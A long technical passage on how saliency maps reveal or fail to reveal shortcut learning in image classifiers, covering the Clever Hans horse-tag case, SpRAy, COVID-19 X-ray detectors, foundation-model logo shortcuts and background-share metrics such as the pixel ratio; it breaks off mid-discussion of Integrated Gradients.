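Saliency maps exposed a shortcut when Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on pictures of horses. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the class score back to the pixels layer by layer. The deep network's maps put most of the weight on the horse and its rider, but for some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's maps put it on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The researchers then found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures, all from the same horse-themed website. The tags had been there for almost a decade without anyone noticing the problem.

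To test this suspicion, the researchers edited a few pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, which shows that it relied on the tag. The deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse, so the tag can also cause an error. However, the car stood on a green meadow, and that background may have contributed to the error.

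A comparison across the test pictures of horses is consistent with these edits. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was present, while the deep network did about equally well either way. But such comparisons can mislead. Both classifiers also did better on pictures with show-jumping hurdles, though according to the maps, only the Fisher vector classifier relies on the hurdles. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse in mid-jump, a pose that naturally goes with hurdles. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the maps because the comparison can't separate the hurdle from the pose.

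Lapuschkin and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts* recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing their faces. Hiding the face was an intervention, like removing the tag. In machine learning, the term means a model relies on a shortcut.

### Finding shortcuts by clustering maps

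An engineer who looks at a few maps may never come across a picture with a tag, and looking at thousands is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only needs to inspect a few from each:

1. **Compute the maps.** The program computes a map for every image of interest, for example all the horse pictures in the test set.
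2. **Shrink them to one size.** It divides each map into a grid and adds up the weight in each cell. The researchers used 20 × 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. **Cluster them.** It links each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps, and looks for groups with many links inside and few between them.
4. **Inspect the clusters that the eigengap picks out.** The eigengap is a jump in a list of numbers, the eigenvalues, that the program computes from the links.

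Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and let D be the diagonal matrix that lists how many links each map has. The program computes the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

and puts them in increasing order. The number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of groups that have no links between them. Suppose there are six maps, three with their weight on the horse and three with their weight on the tag, and each is linked to the two others of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them. If we add one link between a horse map and a tag map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. There is now only one 0, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which makes classes with different numbers of images comparable.)

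The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps jumped after the third and the fourth. The researchers identified four groups of maps. One had the weight on the horse and rider, one had it on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two had it on the tag, in upright and in wide pictures. They found no separate groups like these when they clustered the photographs or the deep network's maps. The tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it can receive most of the weight in a map.

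Finding the tag again was a fairly easy test, because the researchers already knew about it. SpRAy also found a shortcut they had missed, this time in the deep network. To make oblong photographs square for the network, they had repeated the pixels at the edge, which produces smooth blue bands above and below an aeroplane in a clear sky. The researchers had looked through maps from all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong, but the clustering picked out a small group of aeroplane maps with strong weight on these bands. A little weight along the edge of a map is easy to dismiss as noise until the same pattern shows up in many maps.

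Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed how they filled the bands. Random noise lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane pictures the most, and a sky-blue fill lowered it much less. Noise might lower the score just by disrupting the network, so the result from pictures without aeroplanes is more convincing. Sky-blue bands raised the "aeroplane" score of those pictures, and bands at the top and bottom raised it more than bands at the sides. The network therefore relied on the bands, although the researchers don't think they were its main way of recognising aeroplanes.

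SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it works best for cues that appear in the same place across images. Trees behind a road sign change position between photographs, so maps that highlight them may not form a separate group. A person also has to decide what each group means, because some, such as "horse and rider", are not shortcuts.

### The husky and the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a shortcut into their well-known husky and wolf classifier to see whether people would detect it. They chose 20 training images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

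They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then the students saw the same images with LIME maps, which score patches of an image by hiding random selections of them, and answered the same questions. Three independent readers judged which answers mentioned snow or the background.

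| | Before seeing the maps | After seeing the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps clearly helped the students name the cue. But 12 of them had already named it, among other guesses, from the images and predictions alone, and the two errors were strong hints. Some of the change may also have come from thinking about the question for longer, because the students looked at the same pictures a second time and no comparison group did so without maps.

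More importantly, all the students saw a bad classifier, so the study doesn't show whether they would also have lost trust in a good classifier whose maps put weight on the snow. We know this classifier relied on the snow because of how it was built and what it predicted on the 60 further images, but the students had neither piece of evidence. The experiment is good evidence that people can read a correct map of a simple shortcut, but it did not test whether they can recognise an incorrect map.

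### COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and examined what the networks had learned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they created and examined hundreds of models because randomness in training can produce different models from the same instructions.

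Their first training set reproduced a flaw in the earlier studies. Its COVID-19 images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific papers and websites, while its images without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even in the lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly. For a second training set, the researchers took both kinds of image from the same region of Spain, expecting fewer such clues.

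DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with COVID-19 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was lower on images from the other dataset, falling from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. The networks thus lost about half of their advantage over chance in the first case and more than half in the second.

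This drop shows that much of what the networks had learned did not carry over to other hospitals, but it doesn't identify what that was. The researchers first checked other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so differences in what the labels meant didn't explain it either.

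The maps pointed to more specific possible shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative training images. The maps placed some weight on the lungs, where signs of the disease would be, but also on the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, on arrows, on the corners and edges of the image, and on the shoulders, which were usually higher in the COVID-positive images.

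To test the letters, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. They measured the output in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's probability of COVID-19:

- **Image with COVID-19:** the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, so p fell from 99.995% to about 98.8%.
- **Image without COVID-19:** the log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, so p rose from about one in a million to just under 50%.

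Pasting anything into an X-ray might change the output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first image's score as much as the letters did, and judging by the p-value, only four raised the second image's score more than the letters did. The network therefore relied on the letters in these two images. But neither prediction would have changed with a cut-off at 50%.

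Moving a COVID-negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the classifier's log odds of COVID by about 6.5. Only about four in 1,000 random patches had a larger effect, so p was below 1%.

The researchers also trained a generative network to redraw X-rays without COVID-19 so that they resembled those with it, and vice versa. The network often changed the letters and the edges of the image, but it also changed how opaque the lungs looked, as the real disease would. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class, so the changes together were enough to alter the prediction, but the experiment didn't show how much each one mattered.

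The different letter markers were also visible when DeGrave and colleagues averaged the images in each collection. But an average shows what differs between two collections, and a network may not use every difference. The maps narrowed down the features worth testing.

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations. The researchers say only that this may mean the network relies on shortcuts.

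### Shortcuts in pretrained models

Many newer classifiers build on a foundation model, a large network already trained to turn images into useful lists of numbers, usually without labels for the task at hand. An engineer then trains a small classifier on these numbers. If the foundation model relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may rely on it too.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts with BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. When a model gives two images similar lists of numbers, BiLRP explains why by dividing the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. Researchers can therefore examine a foundation model before anyone has chosen the classes.

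The researchers first built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every image from the large American collection correctly, but in the collection gathered from papers and websites, it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40% of the negative images. In two example pairs of COVID-19 images, BiLRP highlighted printed text. The text probably contributed to the false alarms, but any feature typical of that collection could produce the same pattern of errors.

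The researchers tested trucks more directly. BiLRP showed that the original CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers inserted a logo into every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Covering part of the picture with a logo could reduce accuracy somewhat by itself. But a conventionally trained network was generally more stable in these tests, so the covering is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

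Two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched pictures of garbage trucks by the trucks themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training, in which text in a picture often helps the model match the picture with its caption. But SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched pictures of fish by the people in them. On a balanced set of pictures that all contained people, the accuracy of their fish classifiers fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and from 83.1% to 75.6%. This is weaker evidence than the logo test because the researchers selected different pictures instead of editing the same ones, and fish may be harder to identify in pictures with people.

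### What the successes have in common

A person can see and name the copyright tag, the blue bands, the snow, the letters on the X-rays and the logo. Each occupies a definite part of the picture, so a map can mark it separately from the object. In most of these cases, a researcher could also test the suspicion directly by cutting the feature out, pasting it in or replacing it.

Kauffmann and colleagues describe a shortcut that an ordinary saliency map would not have been enough to identify. Such a map shows where the weight is but not which property of the pixels matters there. They studied a simple program that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of flawless products. Its maps put most of the weight on the actual defects but some on the background, with no object there to explain it. The researchers had to break the images down into coarse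 and fine patterns to find that this weight came mostly from very fine detail. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality had improved.

We also can't estimate from these cases how often a map that suggests a shortcut is right, because researchers are more likely to publish a suspicion they confirmed than one they couldn't. Estimating that rate requires testing maps on classifiers with known shortcuts and counting the misses and false alarms.

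Of the two main ways to confirm a shortcut, editing an image gives stronger evidence because it tests one named cue. An outside test set tests everything that differs between two places at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cue. A shortcut that works in both places can also go undetected. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks tested on images from other hospitals could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector can rely on it and still pass the outside test.

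## Does use of the background show that a classifier is faulty?

A classifier that uses the background is not necessarily faulty. A copyright tag in a horse picture is clearly a shortcut once someone notices it, but saliency on a hedge, a strip of sky or the rim of pixels around a road sign is harder to judge because these may be useful evidence. Engineers usually treat a low share of saliency on the object as a warning. That share also depends on the object's size, how coarse the map is and what the classifier had to learn, so a sound classifier can have a low share.

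### The pixel ratio

The pixel ratio is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls inside the object mask. If Aₚ is the score of pixel p and M is the set of pixels in the mask, then

PR = Σ_{p in M} max(0, Aₚ) / Σ_{all p} max(0, Aₚ)

The background share is 1 − PR. As an example, divide a photograph of a road sign into ten equal regions, four on the sign and six on the background, and suppose a map gives them these scores:

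- **Sign:** 3, 2, 1 and −1
- **Background:** 4, 0, 0, 0, −2 and −3

The positive scores add up to 6 on the sign and 4 on the background, so the pixel ratio is 6/10 = 0.60 and the background share is 0.40.

Some researchers use this kind of number to grade the classifier, while others use it to grade the map, as in the following three papers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls a measure similar to the pixel ratio "relevance mass accuracy" and assumes that most of the relevance should lie inside the mask. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) defines an explanation's quality as its agreement with a mask drawn by an expert. In their earlier paper on Synset Signset Germany, Sielemann and colleagues also took a higher ratio to mean a better explanation, including for signs with motion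 blur.

We can't use a saliency map's background share to judge both the classifier and the map at once. A share of 0.40 could mean that the classifier relies on the background and the map shows this correctly, or that the classifier relies on the sign and the map is wrong. We can use the share to judge the classifier only if we trust the map, and to judge the map only if we already know what the classifier relies on.

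### The object's share of the image

A map that spreads its weight evenly over the picture has a pixel ratio equal to the object's share of the picture's area. The sign in the example covers 40% of the picture, so an even map would score 0.40, and 0.60 means the weight is somewhat concentrated on the sign. If the sign covered 60% of the picture, a ratio of 0.60 would match an even map. If it covered 80%, the same ratio would mean the background had more weight per pixel than the sign.

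The outside-inside ratio corrects for area by comparing averages:

μ = (average score per background pixel) / (average score per object pixel)

For the positive scores in the example, the ratio is (4/6) / (6/4) = 0.44, so a background region has a little under half the weight of a sign region. An even map gives a ratio of 1. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) used this measure on PASCAL VOC to compare a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network, the same two kinds of classifier as in the copyright tag example. The Fisher vector classifier generally had the higher ratio, especially for boats and aeroplanes. Its ratio was also high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which tend to share the same indoor scenery, but low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes.

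Area can also distort comparisons between objects of different shapes. For one of Sielemann and colleagues' networks, the average pixel ratio was 0.738 on rectangular signs, 0.669 on circular signs and 0.624 on triangular ones. They suspected that the coarse grid of their maps caused the differences, but the order stayed the same on finer grids. A simpler explanation is that a rectangle fills all of the smallest box around it, a circle 79% and a triangle half. If the pictures leave similar margins around every sign, an even map would produce the same order. The researchers do not report how much of the picture the signs cover, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from area.

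### Masks, grids and negative scores

The pixel ratio also depends on where the mask ends. Many datasets provide only bounding boxes, and *Restricting the Flow* (2020) warns that these can include irrelevant areas when the object isn't rectangular. If a triangular sign stands in front of a hedge, any weight on the hedge in the upper corners of the box counts as weight on the sign.

Even with an exact outline, saliency just outside a sign is hard to interpret. A network can recognise a triangle by the contrast between its border and whatever is behind it, and that contrast involves pixels on both sides of the outline. The saliency may therefore reflect the sign's shape rather than the trees behind it. In one analysis, *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) deals with this by dividing pictures of plants into a core, a background and a boundary band, made by growing and shrinking the plant's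 outline by six pixels. The same division would help with road signs.

A coarse map blurs this edge further. Sielemann and colleagues computed Kernel SHAP for regions of 32 × 32 pixels, a 7 × 7 grid on a 224-pixel image. If half of a region lies on the sign, half of its score counts as background, even if the classifier used only the half on the sign. The pixel ratio fell when the researchers tried grids of 14 × 14 and 28 × 28, although a finer grid would be expected to reduce this spillover and raise the ratio. They don't explain why, but noise is one possibility. They fitted the 7 × 7 maps to 1,000 partly hidden copies of each picture, and a 28 × 28 grid has 784 regions. If they kept to 1,000 copies, they had hardly more copies than values to estimate, and the resulting noise would spread over the whole picture and pull the ratio towards the sign's share of the area. Whatever the reason,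 pixel ratios from grids of different sizes are not comparable.

The ratio also depends on how negative scores are treated. *Attribution Through the Decoder* uses absolute values because it evaluates where a method puts weight, not whether that weight raises or lowers the output. In the example, this gives 7/(7 + 9) = 0.44. Adding up the raw scores gives 5/(5 − 1) = 1.25, which cannot be a share because it exceeds 1. A ratio that uses only positive scores is undefined when every score is negative, as *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) points out. Sielemann and colleagues describe their denominator once as the absolute value of all scores and once as the sum of the positive ones. The second description fits the formula in their earlier paper.

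Leaving out the negative scores can hide the cause of an error. If the trees behind the children warning sign lower the score for "children", they have negative values in the map for that class. The pixel ratio ignores these values, so it can be 1.0 for the correct class even though the trees caused the error.

### Other scores for the same map

The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) uses both this test and an energy-based version, which measures the share of the weight inside a bounding box and so resembles the pixel ratio. Rank accuracy, which the CLEVR-XAI paper also uses, selects the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contains, and counts how many fall inside the mask. *Restricting the Flow* favours such a ranking because a few extreme pixels can dominate a sum. When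 it summed the weight inside the box instead, plain gradient maps scored best for ResNet-50 for this reason.

Other measures ignore the size of the scores. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that users care more about the share of positively scored pixels that lie on the object. An overlap score treats the positively scored pixels as a region and measures how well it coincides with the object, as the localisation score in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) does with bounding boxes. The ten regions of the example show how far these measures can differ:

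| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel ratio | Positive weight on the sign with all positive weight | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Ratio of absolute values | Absolute weight on the sign with all absolute weight | 7/16 = 0.44 |
| Pointing game | Position of the highest score with the sign | Miss |
| Rank accuracy | Four highest regions with the four sign regions | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Share of positive regions | Positive regions on the sign with all positive regions | 3/4 = 0.75 |
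| Overlap | Regions both positive and on the sign with regions that are either | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The map fails the pointing game but does fairly well on rank accuracy. Which measure is more useful depends on the suspected cue. A copyright tag with the highest score would cause a miss in the pointing game but hardly change the rank accuracy, because it covers so few pixels. If the classifier gives slight weight to trees that cover half the picture, this could lower the pixel ratio without affecting the pointing game. All of these measures assume that the weight belongs on the object, so none of them can show whether weight elsewhere is a fault.

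### What "Lost in Context" found

Adhikari and colleagues measured the background share directly, under the name "context volume attribution":

V_C = Σ A · (1 − M) / Σ A

Here M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. For maps without negative scores, such as those from Grad-CAM, V_C equals the background share defined above. The researchers measured V_C on 3,602 pictures with replaced backgrounds and on 10,149 pictures in which they had disturbed only the background, with fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation. They left out pictures that were 30% background or less, and computed each map for the class that the network ranked first.

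In one comparison, the network with the higher background share also lost more accuracy when the background changed. A ResNet-50 trained only on the smaller ImageNet-9 collection had a background share above 60% in Score-CAM maps, while an ordinary ResNet-50 stayed below 40%. New backgrounds lowered the first network's accuracy by 14.9 percentage points on average and the second's by 10.0. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that networks trained on more data rely less on context. However, their EfficientNet, first trained on an even larger collection, lost 15.0 points, so more data is evidently not enough by itself to reduce this reliance.

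They also found that the background share was higher in misclassified pictures than in correctly classified ones, by about 20% with replaced backgrounds and 10% with disturbed ones. This difference may not justify treating a high background share as a warning, because the maps for misclassified pictures show the support for the wrong class. If that class is "lakeside", the weight should be on the lake.

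When the researchers used images with everything except the object blacked out, more than 30% of the saliency weight still fell on the black area. Backgrounds of white noise or a uniform mean colour gave similar results, both for convolutional networks and for a vision transformer. Adhikari and colleagues attribute this to a defect in the saliency methods, which assign importance to pixels that contain no information. Some of the weight may also spill over from the object because the maps are coarse, or reflect a response to the object's outline, which is very clear against black. The black background also affected classification, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.9% to 88.1%. But none of the background weight in these images can come from a correlation between the object and its scenery, so a background share of 30% in an ordinary photograph gives an engineer little reason to suspect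 such a correlation.

The background share was similar for objects that filled 30 to 50% of the picture and for objects that filled less than 20%, which is some evidence that the measure doesn't simply follow the area. The weight was therefore much denser on the small objects. If the background share is 0.40 in both cases, an object that fills 40% of the picture has 1.5 times the weight that an even map would give it, and an object that fills 15% has 4 times the weight that an even map would give it.

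### Six sets of road signs

Researchers can rarely tell how strongly background and class are correlated in photographs from the web, so Sielemann and colleagues rendered their own images. They used the 82 types of sign that they had sorted by likely surroundings (25 circular, 25 triangular, 25 rectangular and 7 others), with 70 urban and 70 natural environments. Each sign appeared in its most probable environment in the correlated datasets, while the program chose environments at random from both groups for the uncorrelated ones.

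They made three versions of each, for six datasets in total. In the frontal version the camera always faced the sign. In the medium and high versions it turned sideways by a random angle, with standard deviations of 13.3° and 26.6° respectively, and tilted less in the other directions. Each dataset had 500 training and 600 test images per type of sign. The researchers trained three networks on every dataset: two sizes of a modern convolutional design (ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and the older ResNet-50.

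They then computed Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM maps for all 18 networks on the same 16,400 pictures, a third of the correlated frontal test set. Because the signs were the same for every network, the area of the signs can't explain differences between networks. The table lists the average pixel ratios, with an asterisk where the network trained on correlated backgrounds had the higher ratio.

| Network | Camera variation in training | Kernel SHAP, uncorrelated | Kernel SHAP, correlated | Grad-CAM, uncorrelated | Grad-CAM, correlated |
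|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Frontal | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587* |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Medium | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | High | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Frontal | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Medium | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | High | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
| ResNet-50 | Frontal | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
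| ResNet-50 | Medium | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920* |
| ResNet-50 | High | 0.737 | 0.741* | 0.920 | 0.916 |

In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the network trained on correlated backgrounds had the lower pixel ratio and so put more of its weight on the background. The differences were small with Kernel SHAP, at most 0.026, but reached 0.128 with Grad-CAM. ResNet-50 hardly differed between the two kinds of training, which the researchers take as a sign that the background could not help it much. They had also expected more camera variation to draw weight towards the edges of the sign, where the distortion shows, but found no clear trend.

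### Is the extra background weight a fault?

The accuracies suggest that it isn't. These are the results for ConvNeXt-Small with frontal pictures after 100 rounds of training, averaged over three training runs:

| Trained on | Tested on uncorrelated backgrounds | Tested on correlated backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated backgrounds | 99.83% | 99.88% |
| Correlated backgrounds | 99.80% | 99.89% |

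All four figures lie within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other. The network with the higher background share was, if anything, slightly better on pictures like those it had trained on. The same was true for every network and camera setting at that stage, by 0.01 to 0.04 points. Sielemann and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0001 for this advantage. Their test somewhat overstates the evidence because it counts each training run twice, at its best round and at its last, but the direction is very consistent.

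The error rate of the network trained on correlated backgrounds rose from 0.11% to 0.20% when the correlation was removed from the test pictures. The uncorrelated pictures were probably a little harder, because the network trained on random backgrounds also did 0.05 points worse on them, although it had no such correlation to lose. That leaves an increase of roughly 0.04 points, or 20 pictures out of 49,200, due to the first network having learned where signs usually stand.

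Ranking the network designs by pixel ratio would also give the wrong order of accuracy. ResNet-50 had the highest pixel ratios by both saliency methods but the lowest accuracy of the three networks, though the margins were again very small.

A second experiment suggests another reason why a sound classifier might give weight to the area near the sign. Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of one shape only and compared them, on the same test pictures, with networks that had to recognise all 82 types. In Kernel SHAP maps of ConvNeXt-Small, the pixel ratio rose from 0.647 to 0.689 for circular signs, from 0.583 to 0.657 for triangular signs and from 0.722 to 0.753 for rectangular signs. It also rose in the other two networks, and every increase was larger than the largest effect of background correlation in the Kernel SHAP maps.

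The researchers suggest that the outline helps a network tell triangles from circles, and that detecting an outline means comparing the sign with its background. If all the signs are triangles, the outline no longer distinguishes them, and the network can rely on the symbol. This is plausible, but the experiment changed more than the shapes. Training on one shape also cut the number of classes from 82 to 25 and the number of training images from 41,000 to 12,500. An easier task might alter the maps in some other way. Training a network on 25 classes of signs with mixed shapes could help separate the two explanations.

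A useful correlation between background and class can therefore raise the background share, and so, probably, can the need to see an object's outline. Neither is a mistake in training, but the correlation may become a problem depending on where someone plans to use the classifier, which the pixel ratio does not measure.

### How far the road-sign result can be trusted

The confidence intervals around the pixel ratios are narrow, at most ±0.0035 for Kernel SHAP and ±0.0070 for Grad-CAM. However, they only show how much the average could vary with a different choice of pictures, not with retraining the same network from a different random start. Sielemann and colleagues repeated the training for the accuracies, but the ratios appear to come from one run per condition. A difference of 0.026 between two networks might therefore be partly due to chance variation in training.

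The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size for any one network is not. With Kernel SHAP, eight of the nine pairs favour the uncorrelated training. If each direction were equally likely, eight or more pairs would do so only about 2% of the time.

The disagreement between the two saliency methods is more serious. When both methods are applied to the same two ConvNeXt-Small networks and the same frontal pictures, the network trained on correlated backgrounds has a pixel ratio 0.026 lower than the other network's under Kernel SHAP, but 0.041 higher under Grad-CAM. An engineer who had used only Grad-CAM would have concluded that the correlation made the network rely more on the sign.

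The methods also rank the two ConvNeXts differently. Sielemann and colleagues write that networks with more parameters have lower pixel ratios. The Grad-CAM results fit this claim. After training on uncorrelated frontal pictures, the larger ConvNeXt-Small has a ratio of 0.547, far below ConvNeXt-Tiny's 0.815. With Kernel SHAP, however, ConvNeXt-Small has the higher ratio on all six training sets. A fixed threshold for an acceptable pixel ratio would make little sense, because the choice of saliency method can change the background share by much more than the correlation did.

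### Leaves on a plain background

Weight on the background doesn't prove a fault, but Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, treat weight on the object as evidence against one. They studied a small convolutional network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, a South Asian vegetable. They photographed leaves and radish roots under controlled light against a uniform background, producing 12,432 pictures in 12 classes. The network misclassified only 9 of 1,870 test pictures. In Grad-CAM maps for eight of the classes, the highest weight lay on the leaf and little fell on the background. They call this "direct evidence" that the network had not adopted the background as a shortcut.

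The trouble is that the background offered no shortcut to adopt. If b is the same in every picture, it carries no information about the class y:

p(y | b) = p(y)

Training can't reward a network for using a background that doesn't predict the class. The maps for these pictures may therefore look the same whether or not the network would readily learn to recognise a disease by the soil around the plant. In the road-sign study, the background did predict the class in half of the datasets, so a low background share is more informative there because the network could have learned to use the background.

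Real backgrounds are never identical. If all the photographs of one disease came from a single session with slightly yellower light, the tint would predict the class, but it would cover the leaf as well as the background. A network could detect the tint on the leaf, and the map would then highlight the leaf. These maps can therefore only be evidence against the use of a separate cue in a definite place away from the plant, such as a label or a stain, and only if Grad-CAM would have picked it up.

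The network may also depend on the background without any map showing it. It was trained only on leaves against a plain surface, so it never had to learn to ignore soil, weeds or other leaves. Putting the same leaf in a field might well change the network's output. By the definition of reliance, the network would then rely on the background, even though the background had no weight in the original map. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested cluttered backgrounds and partial occlusion. They report accuracies of 98.71% and 99.05% on two other collections and suggest that the maps help explain this success. But they retrained the network on each collection, so the results don't show how the original network would perform in new surroundings.

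It is also uncertain whether the maps show the network using the diseased spots, as the paper claims. The leaf fills most of the frame, so even a map that weighted all pixels equally would put most of its weight there, and nobody has yet compared the maps with experts' outlines of the spots. Mandal and colleagues did test the maps on 200 pictures by removing pixels in order of their weight and measuring the area under the network's confidence curve, which is smaller when confidence falls faster. Removing the highest-weighted pixels first gave areas of 0.356 and 0.340 for two versions of Grad-CAM, while removing pixels at random reduced confidence faster, with an area of 0.225. They attribute this to the evidence being spread over the whole leaf, so that enough of it survives when one compact region disappears. When they instead restored pixels to a blurred picture, the maps did slightly better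 than chance, with areas of 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902, where larger is better. But if the evidence is spread over the leaf, the maps give little support to the claim that the network relies on the spots in particular.

In a further check, replacing the learned weights in the last part of the network with random numbers made the maps lose their shape. The maps therefore depend on what the network learned, but so would the maps of a network that had learned a shortcut.

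The researchers found the network's clearest weakness by brightening the test images. Accuracy fell from 99.57% to 90.21% at the mildest of five levels and to 23.85% at the strongest. The network fails in bright light even though its saliency maps highlight the leaf.

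## How do saliency maps change with lighting, blur and weather?

A change in lighting can alter both a classifier's prediction and its saliency map. An engineer who sees both change may conclude that the new map explains the new prediction. The additive toy model, score = 2o + b, shows how that conclusion can be wrong. Here again, o is the evidence from the sign and b is the evidence from its surroundings.

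### A shadow on the sign

Suppose a classifier's score is 2o + b, where o is the input from a sign and b is the input from the trees behind it. In good light, o and b are both 1, so the sign contributes 2 of the 3 points and gets 67% of the attribution. If a shadow then falls on the sign but not on the trees, o drops to 0.3. The sign now contributes 0.6 of 1.6 points, so its share falls to 37.5%, although the model's weights haven't changed.

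Suppose the model needs a score of 2 to recognise the sign, and it succeeds in good light but fails in the shade. The shadow caused the error, because with a little more light on the sign, at o = 0.5, the score would have reached 2. But most of the attribution is now on the trees, so the engineer might well record the background as the cause in her log. The trees were in fact raising the score, which falls to 0.6 if she removes them, even further below the threshold.

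The model relies on the trees as much in the shade as in good light, because removing them lowers the score by 1 point in both. The coloured overlay can hide this because many programs scale each map's colours to that map's highest value. The trees then go from half strength (1 out of 2) in good light to full strength (1 out of 1) in the shade.

Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give 0.6 and 1 for the shaded sign. The plain gradient still gives 2 and 1. Two engineers whose software uses different methods could therefore disagree about whether the map had changed.

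If the light fades evenly, the shares stay the same. Multiplying both inputs by a factor k gives

2ko / (2ko + kb) = 2o / (2o + b)

At k = 0.5 the score is 1.5, so the model fails, but the sign's share is still 67%.

| Situation | Score | Sign's share | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 3 | 67% | Yes |
| Shadow on the sign | 1.6 | 37.5% | No |
| Shadow on the sign, trees removed | 0.6 | 100% | No |
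| Sign and trees at half strength | 1.5 | 67% | No |

The map with all its weight on the sign accompanies the lowest score, and even dimming causes an error without shifting the map's weight. Real dusk may lie somewhere between even dimming and a shadow on the sign. The symbol on a sign can become illegible while the outline of the trees still stands out against the sky, and then even dimming has the same effect as a shadow on the sign.

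### Dark pixels and the black baseline

Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, also give dark pixels little attribution because of how they compute it. If a shadow lowers a pixel from 0.9 to 0.3, its Integrated Gradients attribution falls to a third even if the average gradient stays the same.

The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that measures contrast. Let w be the brightness of the white field on a warning sign and s the brightness of the black symbol, and let the score be w − s. With w = 1 and s = 0, the score is 1. Integrated Gradients then gives two opposite maps:

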